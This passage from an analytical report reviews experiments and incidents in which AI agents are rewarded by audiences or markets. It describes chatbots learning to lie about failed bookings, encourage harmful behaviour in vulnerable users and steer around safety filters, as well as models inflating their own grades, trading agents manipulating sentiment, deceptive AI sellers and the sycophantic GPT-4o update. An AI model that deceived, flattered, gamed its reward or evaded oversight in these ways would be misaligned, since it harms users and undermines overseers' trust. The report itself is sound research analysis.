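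Neither experiment tested whether AI can persuade people to think better of the AI itself, which is what a reflexive objective would reward. This might be easier in one respect, because any answer a chatbot gives can affect the user's opinion of that answer, whereas it can promote a policy only when the subject comes up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of how much they had learned were about 12 points lower when the AI had to be slow and brief. Inaccurate claims predicted a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones did. Users may therefore approve of an answer because it contains an impressive amount of information, whether or not that information is true.

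Persuading users that an answer is good could also be harder, because they can sometimes test it. Someone who asks for help with a broken spreadsheet will soon find out whether the advice works, but few people can test an argument about basic income.

### When a pushed score lasts

A false lead lasts longer when more people copy others instead of judging for themselves. Suppose song B has more downloads than song A, although 70 percent of people who judge for themselves prefer A. If everyone else copies a randomly chosen earlier listener, A's share of downloads will eventually approach 70 percent, but this may take a very long time. If half of new listeners copy, total downloads must grow to about four times their current number to halve the gap between A's share and 70 percent. If nine in ten copy, they must grow to about a thousand times their current number.

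If copiers instead choose whichever song is ahead, the false lead can become permanent. If half of listeners copy, A gets only 35 percent of new downloads while it is behind, so it never catches up. If a fifth copy, it gets 56 percent and eventually overtakes B. In this example, A recovers only if fewer than about 29 percent of listeners copy.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that real audiences usually correct a false lead. It reanalyses earlier experiments in which an inferior option began well ahead, and finds that the better option gained ground in every one. In a new, longer experiment, the better option always ended up ahead. The paper predicts exceptions when quality is hard to judge, when choosing the less popular option puts people at a disadvantage, or when no alternative is much better. These exceptions would explain why the best songs in the reversed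 chart recovered while most of the others did not.

Prices also seem to recover more when traders have an independent source of information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, prices recovered by 47 percent within a week if the same question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and by 23 percent if it didn't. They recovered by 33 percent in markets with more traders than the median and by 17 percent in those with fewer. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the pattern. The Metaculus comparison is also statistically weak.

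Racetrack odds can correct quickly. In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. They suggest that regular bettors already agreed on roughly what the odds should be. Camerer also withdrew his money, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in the market.

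How an audience encounters a score may also matter. A comment's rating stays on the page and can influence each new reader, but nobody reminds a participant of an opinion they formed in one conversation months ago. An AI system that talks to the same people every day could repeat its arguments, though Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that their covert chatbot's effect grew over eight weeks.

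An agent that pushes up a price can profit even if the rise is temporary, as long as it sells before the price falls back, like the CEOs who sold shares soon after releasing good news. A correction a month later would not remove that agent's incentive.

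## Experiments with AI agents rewarded by audiences or markets

In the experiments on votes, charts and prices, researchers manipulated a score themselves and watched how people reacted. Experiments with AI agents can help to show whether an agent rewarded for the score would learn to manipulate it unprompted, for instance by comparing the agent's behaviour before and after training.

### Training on sales, votes and engagement

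El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography, and picked one of two versions of a text for each person. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the versions most of the audience preferred.

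Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other texts for disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
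| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Some of these changes are large only in relative terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 percent, but that means about 15 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of about 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen also won almost no extra sales. Llama won more, but the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.13 percentage points, so it must have persuaded the audience mainly in other ways.

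Disinformation increased most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, from 17 posts before training to about 41 after. Llama's posts became more accurate and still won more often. Training on approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, and its effect can differ between models even when the task and audience are the same.

El and Zou also tried a second method that trained the models to predict the audience's comments as well. Gains were slightly larger on average. Disinformation rose further in Qwen's posts, to 4.79 percent, and fell further in Llama's, to 5.53 percent. Some of the errors were small. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article had reported at least 78, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material.

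The study's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3-point gain, Llama's misrepresentation rose 5.7 percent in relative terms.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles that listed traits such as age, education and income, the models' average gains were similar or larger. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still became more common, but election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation in social media posts fell in three of the four training runs. Results that can reverse when the audience is described differently are weak evidence about any particular real audience.

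GPT-4o's judgments add further uncertainty. People checked 20 of its verdicts on sales pitches and disagreed with two. That is good agreement, but 20 verdicts are too few to rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred as misleading. That error rate alone would produce as many flags as GPT-4o gave to the untrained Qwen's pitches.

El and Zou tested one of the gains with people, using sales pitches that Llama wrote after training with the second method. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the simulated audience's 55.9 percent. A simulated audience can therefore be a good guide to which pitch people will like. The test provides little evidence about how people respond to false claims, because few of the pitches contained any. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to recognise and penalise a fabrication.

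### Learning which users to influence

Williams and colleagues found much worse behaviour when they trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users who approved of bad answers. They started with Llama-3-8B, which already had safety training, and repeatedly reinforced answers that earned a thumbs-up and discouraged those that earned a thumbs-down.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often claimed the booking had succeeded, an example of deceptive inflation. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. In another setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and it learned to encourage them to give in.

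The small chatbot learned these habits within a few rounds of training, although it could find better-rated answers only through random variation in its own replies. The same thing happened with other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the users rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-like conversations, where many people would value difficult advice, so they reduced the share of vulnerable users to as little as 2 percent. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

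Suppose that 2 percent of users reward encouragement and 98 percent reward sound advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone pleases 2 percent of users, and one that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 percent. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart pleases all of them. This is only 2 percentage points better than giving everyone sound advice, but the chatbot gets the gain without displeasing any other users.

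The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with background about the user. For vulnerable users, the background implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbot two users who differed only in these traits, it encouraged the vulnerable one and advised the other properly. It also learned to single out the vulnerable group when the background did not call them gullible.

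This kind of harm is hard to find. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13 percent chance of encountering no vulnerable users. After training with that share of vulnerable users, the chatbot also scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues decided how the vulnerable users would respond. In one setting, they made users enjoy the consequences of a harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but the experiment shows that people who reward harmful answers can affect what a chatbot learns even if they are rare. Real users may be harder to tell apart, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have more information about them.

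Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tactics that work on most raters. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' finding that training on feedback from real people can teach models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions.

When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, the trained chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, so it is poor evidence of good or bad intentions, though a developer who read these justifications might conclude that the chatbot had good intentions and poor judgment.

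### Adding safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this behaviour. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75 percent of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

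This is less surprising than it sounds, because the chatbot can learn from both general safety data and users' feedback without conflict. The safety data covers how to respond to typical harmful requests, while the feedback covers one group of people in one kind of conversation.

In the second approach, Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried several versions. One used a detailed list of principles, one scored harm from 1 to 5, and one used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly the best.

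In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was much worse at detecting this. Something similar may have happened among the executives who avoided accounting tricks after Enron but were still willing to cut research to reach the same earnings figure.

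In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. It apparently learned from borderline answers that the filter let through, and then behaved more harmfully than any of them. So a filter that makes few mistakes on individual conversations can still fail to prevent harmful behaviour if the answers just below its threshold all lean towards that behaviour.

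These safeguards were fairly weak by current standards, and a more capable filter might have detected the steering. The experiment is better evidence of how such safeguards can fail than of how often they would fail today.

### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use a model's own judgments to train it. If the model's grade for its own work is also its reward, the agent is its own audience. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies this arrangement. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task.

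A model that always gives itself the top grade of 1 receives more reward than one that grades itself honestly and sometimes gives itself a lower grade. To test whether ordinary training would lead a model to exploit this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence.

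The study compared three arrangements. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy, and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the reward still came from the outside measure. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third used the same instructions, so any difference between their results had to come from whether the grade set the reward.

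When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward instead, accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on the summaries but only about 0.20 on the film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

Part of this gap was ordinary overconfidence. The grades exceeded accuracy on the summaries by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, so the link to the reward accounts for the other 0.37. The accuracy measure may have widened the gap in both arrangements, because it compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score badly.

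Cheating did not always replace the work. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the answers right. In the example at the start of the report, work and influence competed for the same 10 units of effort, but here writing a 1 as the grade took no effort away from the arithmetic. Still, a model that gets full marks for wrong answers earns no extra reward for correct ones, and Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks.

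A false self-grade is also closer to tampering than to influence. A model can write a 1 without evaluating its summary, much as someone with access to a ratings database could enter a false number. Separating the grade from the reward removed the immediate incentive for these small models to inflate their grades. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still do so if it inferred that people use the grades to decide whether to deploy it.

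### Traders that can move prices

A trader's profit depends on prices, which depend on what other traders believe. A trader that can change those beliefs can raise its own score, even though the other traders aren't judging it, much as a company can raise its share price by talking up its shares.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) reports an experiment in a simulated market built from historical Nasdaq orders. One agent learned by trial and error how to trade and how positive or negative to make its social media posts, which a small language model wrote. A second trader read a feed that included these posts and bought or sold according to the feed's overall sentiment. The learning agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and nobody told it what its two controls, trading and post sentiment, did.

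Byrd first ran the market without letting the learning agent post. When the agent could post, its average profit across eight stocks and one fund rose by 50 percent, from about 530 to 800 dollars a session. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to move the second trader in a profitable direction.

The second trader's losses grew by only 14 percent, or 2 to 3 dollars a session, so the learning agent's extra 270 dollars can't have come mainly at that trader's expense. Some of it may have come from trades against the historical orders Byrd replayed, which couldn't react to the agent. Some may also have been luck, since profits for most of the nine varied between trials with a standard deviation of more than 1,000 dollars.

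The set-up favoured the agent in two further ways. Byrd measured the agent's profit on the same hour of data it had trained on, and it made far less money on new data when it traded alone. The second trader couldn't learn to ignore misleading posts, whereas the traders in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's laboratory market allowed for manipulation when they expected it. The result is therefore best read as showing that an agent can discover this form of influence by chance when its audience is fully credulous.

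In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) asked how much data an agent needs to discover price manipulation. Their simulated trader starts and ends with no shares, so it can expect to profit only from the effect of its own trades on the price. They deliberately chose a market in which such a profit is possible.

The experiment compared two ways of finding the best trading strategy. In the first, an agent with no knowledge of how the market worked learned by trial and error over 500 practice runs. The second used the correct formula for how trades move prices, estimated its unknown parameters from 500 or 5,000 past orders, and calculated the best strategy. The table gives the average profit in new simulations, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

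| Method | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, 500 runs | 5 | 5 | 11 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Correct formula, 500 past orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Correct formula, 5,000 past orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |

Trial and error did better than the formula whenever both had the same amount of data, because 500 orders were too few to estimate the formula's numbers well. At medium volatility, for example, one estimate was 0.79 when the true value was 0.1. Strategies based on such poor estimates lost a lot of money. With ten times as much data and a calm market, the formula did better. In a volatile market, random price movements hid the effect of the agent's trades, and no method made a reliable profit. The agent's successes were modest. At medium volatility, it earned about a fifth of the average profit of a strategy calculated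 with full knowledge of the market.

A further reason for caution is that the agent's training reward differed from its profit. The reward gave the agent credit for buying shares, although buying costs money, and the rules then forced it to sell everything at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that reversing the sign of this part of the reward reversed the direction of the agent's trades. The reward may have led the agent to a profitable pattern that it would not have found as quickly if rewarded for profit alone.

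This market also has no audience in the usual sense. A fixed rule determines how the price responds to each trade, so nobody becomes suspicious or stops trading with the agent. Tsaknaki and colleagues make a strong case that an agent does not have to understand a market to exploit a weakness in it. Their simulation can't show how often real markets have weaknesses that last long enough to exploit.

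### What AI sellers say and what they do

The traders learned through training, whereas researchers in the marketplace experiments mostly gave existing language models instructions, such as to maximise profit. These experiments show how a model behaves in a role, and that behaviour may depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could offer high-quality or low-quality goods, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. Buyers then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers could see after a delay.

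A high-quality item cost 4 dollars to make and sold for 8. A low-quality item cost 2 dollars to make and sold for 3 if the seller described it honestly, or for 8 if the seller lied. Sellers made a profit of 6 dollars on each low-quality item they lied about, compared with 4 on each high-quality item. With 18 dollars to spend each round, a seller could make nine low-quality items and earn a profit of 54 dollars by lying about them, or make four high-quality items and earn 16.

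During the experiment, Lei and colleagues asked the sellers hypothetical questions. Every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods if the market were about to close and erase its reputation. About 63 percent said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and 43 percent said they would exploit buyers before anyone had a reputation. Lei and colleagues conclude that sellers concentrate on the weaknesses that are safest to exploit.

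These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do. Each question offered only two options. Some questions, including the one about the market closing, explicitly described the dishonest option as a way to maximise profit, which the instructions had already set as the sellers' only goal. The question about a new identity included the premise that the sellers had earned bad reviews through fraud, whether or not they had.

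The sellers' conduct was milder, with about 46 of 357 sales (13 percent) involving a low-quality item sold as a high-quality one. Low-quality goods were most common in the first round, then stayed between 10 and 13 a round on average, and the market had at least 13 high-quality goods in every round. So the sellers did not all switch to low quality at the end, although they knew which round was the last. However, their written reasoning mentioned deception more often in the last three rounds.

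Reputation did not really affect sales in this market either, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so whatever the seller's rating. A seller who cared only about profit and understood this would have cheated in every sale from the first round. The sellers' relative honesty is therefore the more surprising result. They may have been honest by habit, or they may have believed the statement in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

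Lei and colleagues also tried to tempt the sellers with messages about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Sellers who received these messages made only about 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run. Unlike the others, these sellers could also talk to one another, so the comparison doesn't show that financial pressure makes AI sellers more honest. It does give some idea of how much their conduct can vary with the set-up. A later section covers the study's tests of penalties for false claims.

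### One seller with several names

A seller who can start again under a new name has less to fear from a bad rating. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how well AI buyers cope with such sellers in a simulated used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 seller accounts. A single dishonest seller controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the accounts.

The dishonest seller always offered poor cars and described them as better than they were, using a different writing style for each account. When an account's approval rate fell below 30 percent, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 80 percent. Karten and colleagues built this behaviour into the market, so their results concern the buyers' judgment, not whether AI sellers would choose to cheat.

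The buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. When 3 of the 12 accounts were dishonest, they received less than 5 percent of the market's revenue, and when 9 were dishonest, they received between 10 and 17 percent. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest accounts' ratings fell to between 40 and 50 percent. Buyers thus avoided most of the bad offers, even when three quarters of the accounts were dishonest.

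However, a few mistakes were enough to do serious damage. A mint-condition car was worth $50,000 to a buyer, and a poor one $5,000. A buyer who paid $45,000 for a mint car gained $5,000, but one who paid the same for a poor car lost $40,000, the gain from eight good purchases. Buyers also grew more cautious as the number of dishonest accounts rose from 3 to 9. Purchases fell from about ten to six a round, so honest sellers lost business too.

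Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to compare each price with the claimed condition, check the seller's rating and look for patterns across offers. With 6 dishonest accounts, these instructions cut the dishonest seller's share of revenue by roughly 30 percent, and buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to recognise the dishonest accounts, and its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent. They ran each version of the market only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

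### When reputation encourages a different kind of cheating

Economists call services such as medical treatment and car repair credence goods, because customers have to take the expert's word for what they need. Unlike a used-car buyer, who eventually finds out what they bought, a patient or car owner may never know whether they needed the expensive treatment or repair.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market with four experts and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1. Each customer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who pays whether or not the treatment works.

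An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive treatment for a small one (over-treatment), or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). In theory, selfish experts always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, which competition then pushes down to 3. Customers have their problems solved half the time and gain 2 on average, slightly more than the 1.6 they would get by staying away, so they keep using experts they know are cheating.

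Reputation shouldn't change this if everyone is selfish and knows when the market will end. Experts have no reason to be honest in the last round, so customers expect them to cheat then, regardless of how they behaved before. Experts therefore have no reason to be honest in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first.

Erlei and Meub ran the market for 16 rounds, with and without letting customers recognise the experts they had used before. Reputation often reduced under-treatment and overcharging but increased over-treatment. The effects were small, and customers were not consistently better or worse off.

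A likely reason is that customers can see only whether their problem was solved. An expert who wants them to return has to avoid failures, and the safest way is to give everyone the expensive treatment. This wastes 4 for each customer with a small problem. It resembles what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, in which an agent gives up value to look good to an evaluator who can't see everything.

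The customers made cheating easier by focusing mainly on low prices. They did not consider which treatment would earn the expert more, although they could have used this to predict what the expert would do. They also did little to make experts more honest over time. Reputation and similar measures helped more reliably in earlier experiments with people, so a rating system that works for human buyers and sellers may not work as well when AI agents replace them.

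The experts' instructions mattered much more than reputation did. Experts given no goal, or told to pursue their own interest, planned to cheat whenever they could. They rarely cheated when Erlei and Meub told them to care about total welfare. Experts told to dislike inequality almost never under-treated anyone, but they over-treated much more often. This suggests that whoever writes an AI seller's instructions can affect its honesty more than customers' ratings can, at least when the model follows those instructions as readily as GPT-5.1 did.

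## What deployed AI systems show

Most of the agents in those experiments faced simulated audiences. Deployed AI systems have real ones, but it is often harder to tell who or what is optimizing the score. It could be a training process that adjusts a model, a company that chooses which model to release, or a person who gives an agent its instructions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

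OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

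Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback has 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.74. At 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by the same margin, because the primary signal no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

OpenAI's checks before the release, including a trial with a small number of users, generally looked good. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers, and how people use the model. The trial therefore relied on much the same feedback from the same kind of users as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery was likely to pass.

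Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Approval therefore influenced the outcome both in training and in the decision to release the model.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and would block a release over issues such as deception or personality even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but less with flattery that changes what users think,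 as in Carroll and colleagues' example, where Bob approves of his own conversion.

OpenAI's account of the failed review is credible because it embarrasses the company. Its account of what made the model sycophantic is less conclusive. It offers only an early assessment that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, may each have contributed, and it gives no figures for sycophancy before or after the update. The experiments by Williams and colleagues make user feedback a plausible cause, but they can't show how much it contributed in this case.

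### Choosing the best of many models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard launched in 2023. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The operators turn these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

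Suppose A beats B in three contests out of four, and B beats C in two out of three. A's strength is then three times B's and six times C's, so A should beat C in six contests out of seven, even if the two have never met. On the leaderboard's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of contests.

A developer can raise its leaderboard score by building a better model or by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. The company is the optimizer here, and it shops for ratings much like the bond issuers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model.

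Researchers and the leaderboard's operator, Arena, disagree about how much a developer can raise its best score by testing more versions. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that, in a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the expected best score can only rise as a developer tests more versions. Arena replied that the size of the gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

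If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires only about 5. Chance variation in 3,000 votes alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Arena's estimate therefore seems to include only this chance variation, and Arena attributes any larger gain to real improvements in the model.

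Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the leaderboard itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Arena objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise until new votes correct the higher one.

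New votes don't correct the ranking of a model version that voters actually prefer. According to The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is true if voters prefer answers because they are better. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users who thought it was worse than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

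Developers can also train on the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions taken from the leaderboard. With no leaderboard data, the model won 23.5 percent of the comparisons. With 70 percent, it won 49.9 percent, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena pointed out that a language model, rather than people, judged the answers. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve on this kind of question without gaining general knowledge.

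Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues recommended barring developers from withdrawing scores and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. The rules of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopt neither proposal. Developers may still test several unnamed versions and receive the results privately. But if a developer tested a model before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the luck. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Companies can still pick the version voters like best, whatever the voters' reasons.

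### AI agents with tradable tokens

Some cryptocurrency projects sell tokens linked to an AI agent that is supposed to invest a pool of assets, known as its treasury. The token's price depends on what buyers believe about the agent and its prospects, so token holders can profit from publicity as well as from good investments, as company shareholders can.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied 11 of these treasuries and 925,323 token holders. Most of the tokens peaked in late 2024 or early 2025 and fell by 93 percent on average. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were $34.3 million ahead on paper, while the token holders had together lost $191.7 million. About 62 percent of holders lost money, and the top 1 percent of profitable accounts made 81 percent of all gains.

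The study also reports tokens worth more than 10,000 times the assets their agents managed, compared with a ratio below 1 for established projects in decentralised finance. Its figures show only one project above 10,000, Axelrod, which was not among the 11 treasuries. Axelrod's tokens peaked at a total value of 22.7 million dollars, while its assets never exceeded 2,244 dollars. For ai16z, the largest of the 11, the tokens peaked at 2.7 billion dollars and the assets at 23 million, a ratio of about 118. Even a ratio of 118 is hard to justify by the assets alone, but a token's price can also include hopes of future profits, so the ratio is only a rough sign of overvaluation.

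High token prices may also have increased the treasuries. The treasuries usually peaked in value days or weeks after the tokens did, and Yu and colleagues suggest that rising prices attracted money that later reached the treasuries. This resembles Keynes's point about companies that sell shares at high prices. The ai16z treasury also had ai16z tokens among its three largest holdings, so enthusiasm for the token directly raised the value of the assets meant to support it.

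The losses were very uneven. The median ai16z holder lost less than 4 dollars. Holders of another token, Aiccelerate DAO, made up about 1 percent of all holders but together lost about 166 million dollars, and one account lost 56.7 million. These figures may overstate the cash people lost, because Yu and colleagues inferred purchases from daily changes in each account's balance, and so counted tokens received as gifts or transfers as purchases at that day's price.

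It is unclear whether AI agents were optimizing anything here. In a partly overlapping sample of 10 projects, only three actively traded with pooled funds, and Yu and colleagues could not confirm for any of the three that software rather than a person had started the trades. The developers of ElizaOS, the software behind ai16z, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The people who launched, promoted and traded the tokens may have done most of the optimizing, though the study did not measure promotion or intent.

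Two of the three researchers worked at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and the third at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They attribute the losses to an immature market and say they are not accusing projects of causing them deliberately. Anyone can check the transactions on the blockchain, so the possible conflict of interest matters more for their explanation of the losses than for the figures.

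### Votes and karma on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network for AI agents that works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, and each has a "karma" score that sums up the approval it has received. People set up the agents and write the files that define their personalities. If agents changed their behaviour to win votes, karma would be a reflexive objective with an audience of other AI agents.

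Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoltNet* that agents respond to votes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 percent for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35 percent for those with little. They also found that 71 percent of 9,214 agents wrote posts that matched their self-descriptions less closely after their most upvoted post than before it.

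Part of this pattern would appear even if votes had no effect. If an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, the share of its posts that come after the top one averages (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 45 percent for one with ten. The 35 percent figure for agents with little karma may therefore only reflect how rarely they posted.

Something else must explain the 60 percent figure, and upvotes are only one possibility. More than half of all posts in the data were short commands for creating and trading a token, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. If an agent wrote its most popular post before that day and then began posting these commands, it would have posted more afterwards, and its posts would have matched its description less, whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

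The agents also had little personality to drift from. Feng and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of posts resembled their own agent's description closely enough to exceed a similarity threshold that 5 percent of random pairings of posts and descriptions exceed.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a better comparison. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts, and checked whether each block moved towards the best-rated posts of the previous block and away from the worst-rated. They then repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled votes. The results were almost the same, so agents do not seem to have learned from votes what to write. This test could not detect whether votes affected how often agents posted.

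Votes also seem to be a poor guide to quality. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and found that upvotes had a correlation of only 0.063 with a post's length and 0.018 with whether it contained a link. Length and links are crude measures of quality, but karma was also barely correlated with activity (0.05 across all agents), and the agent with the most karma had written only four posts.

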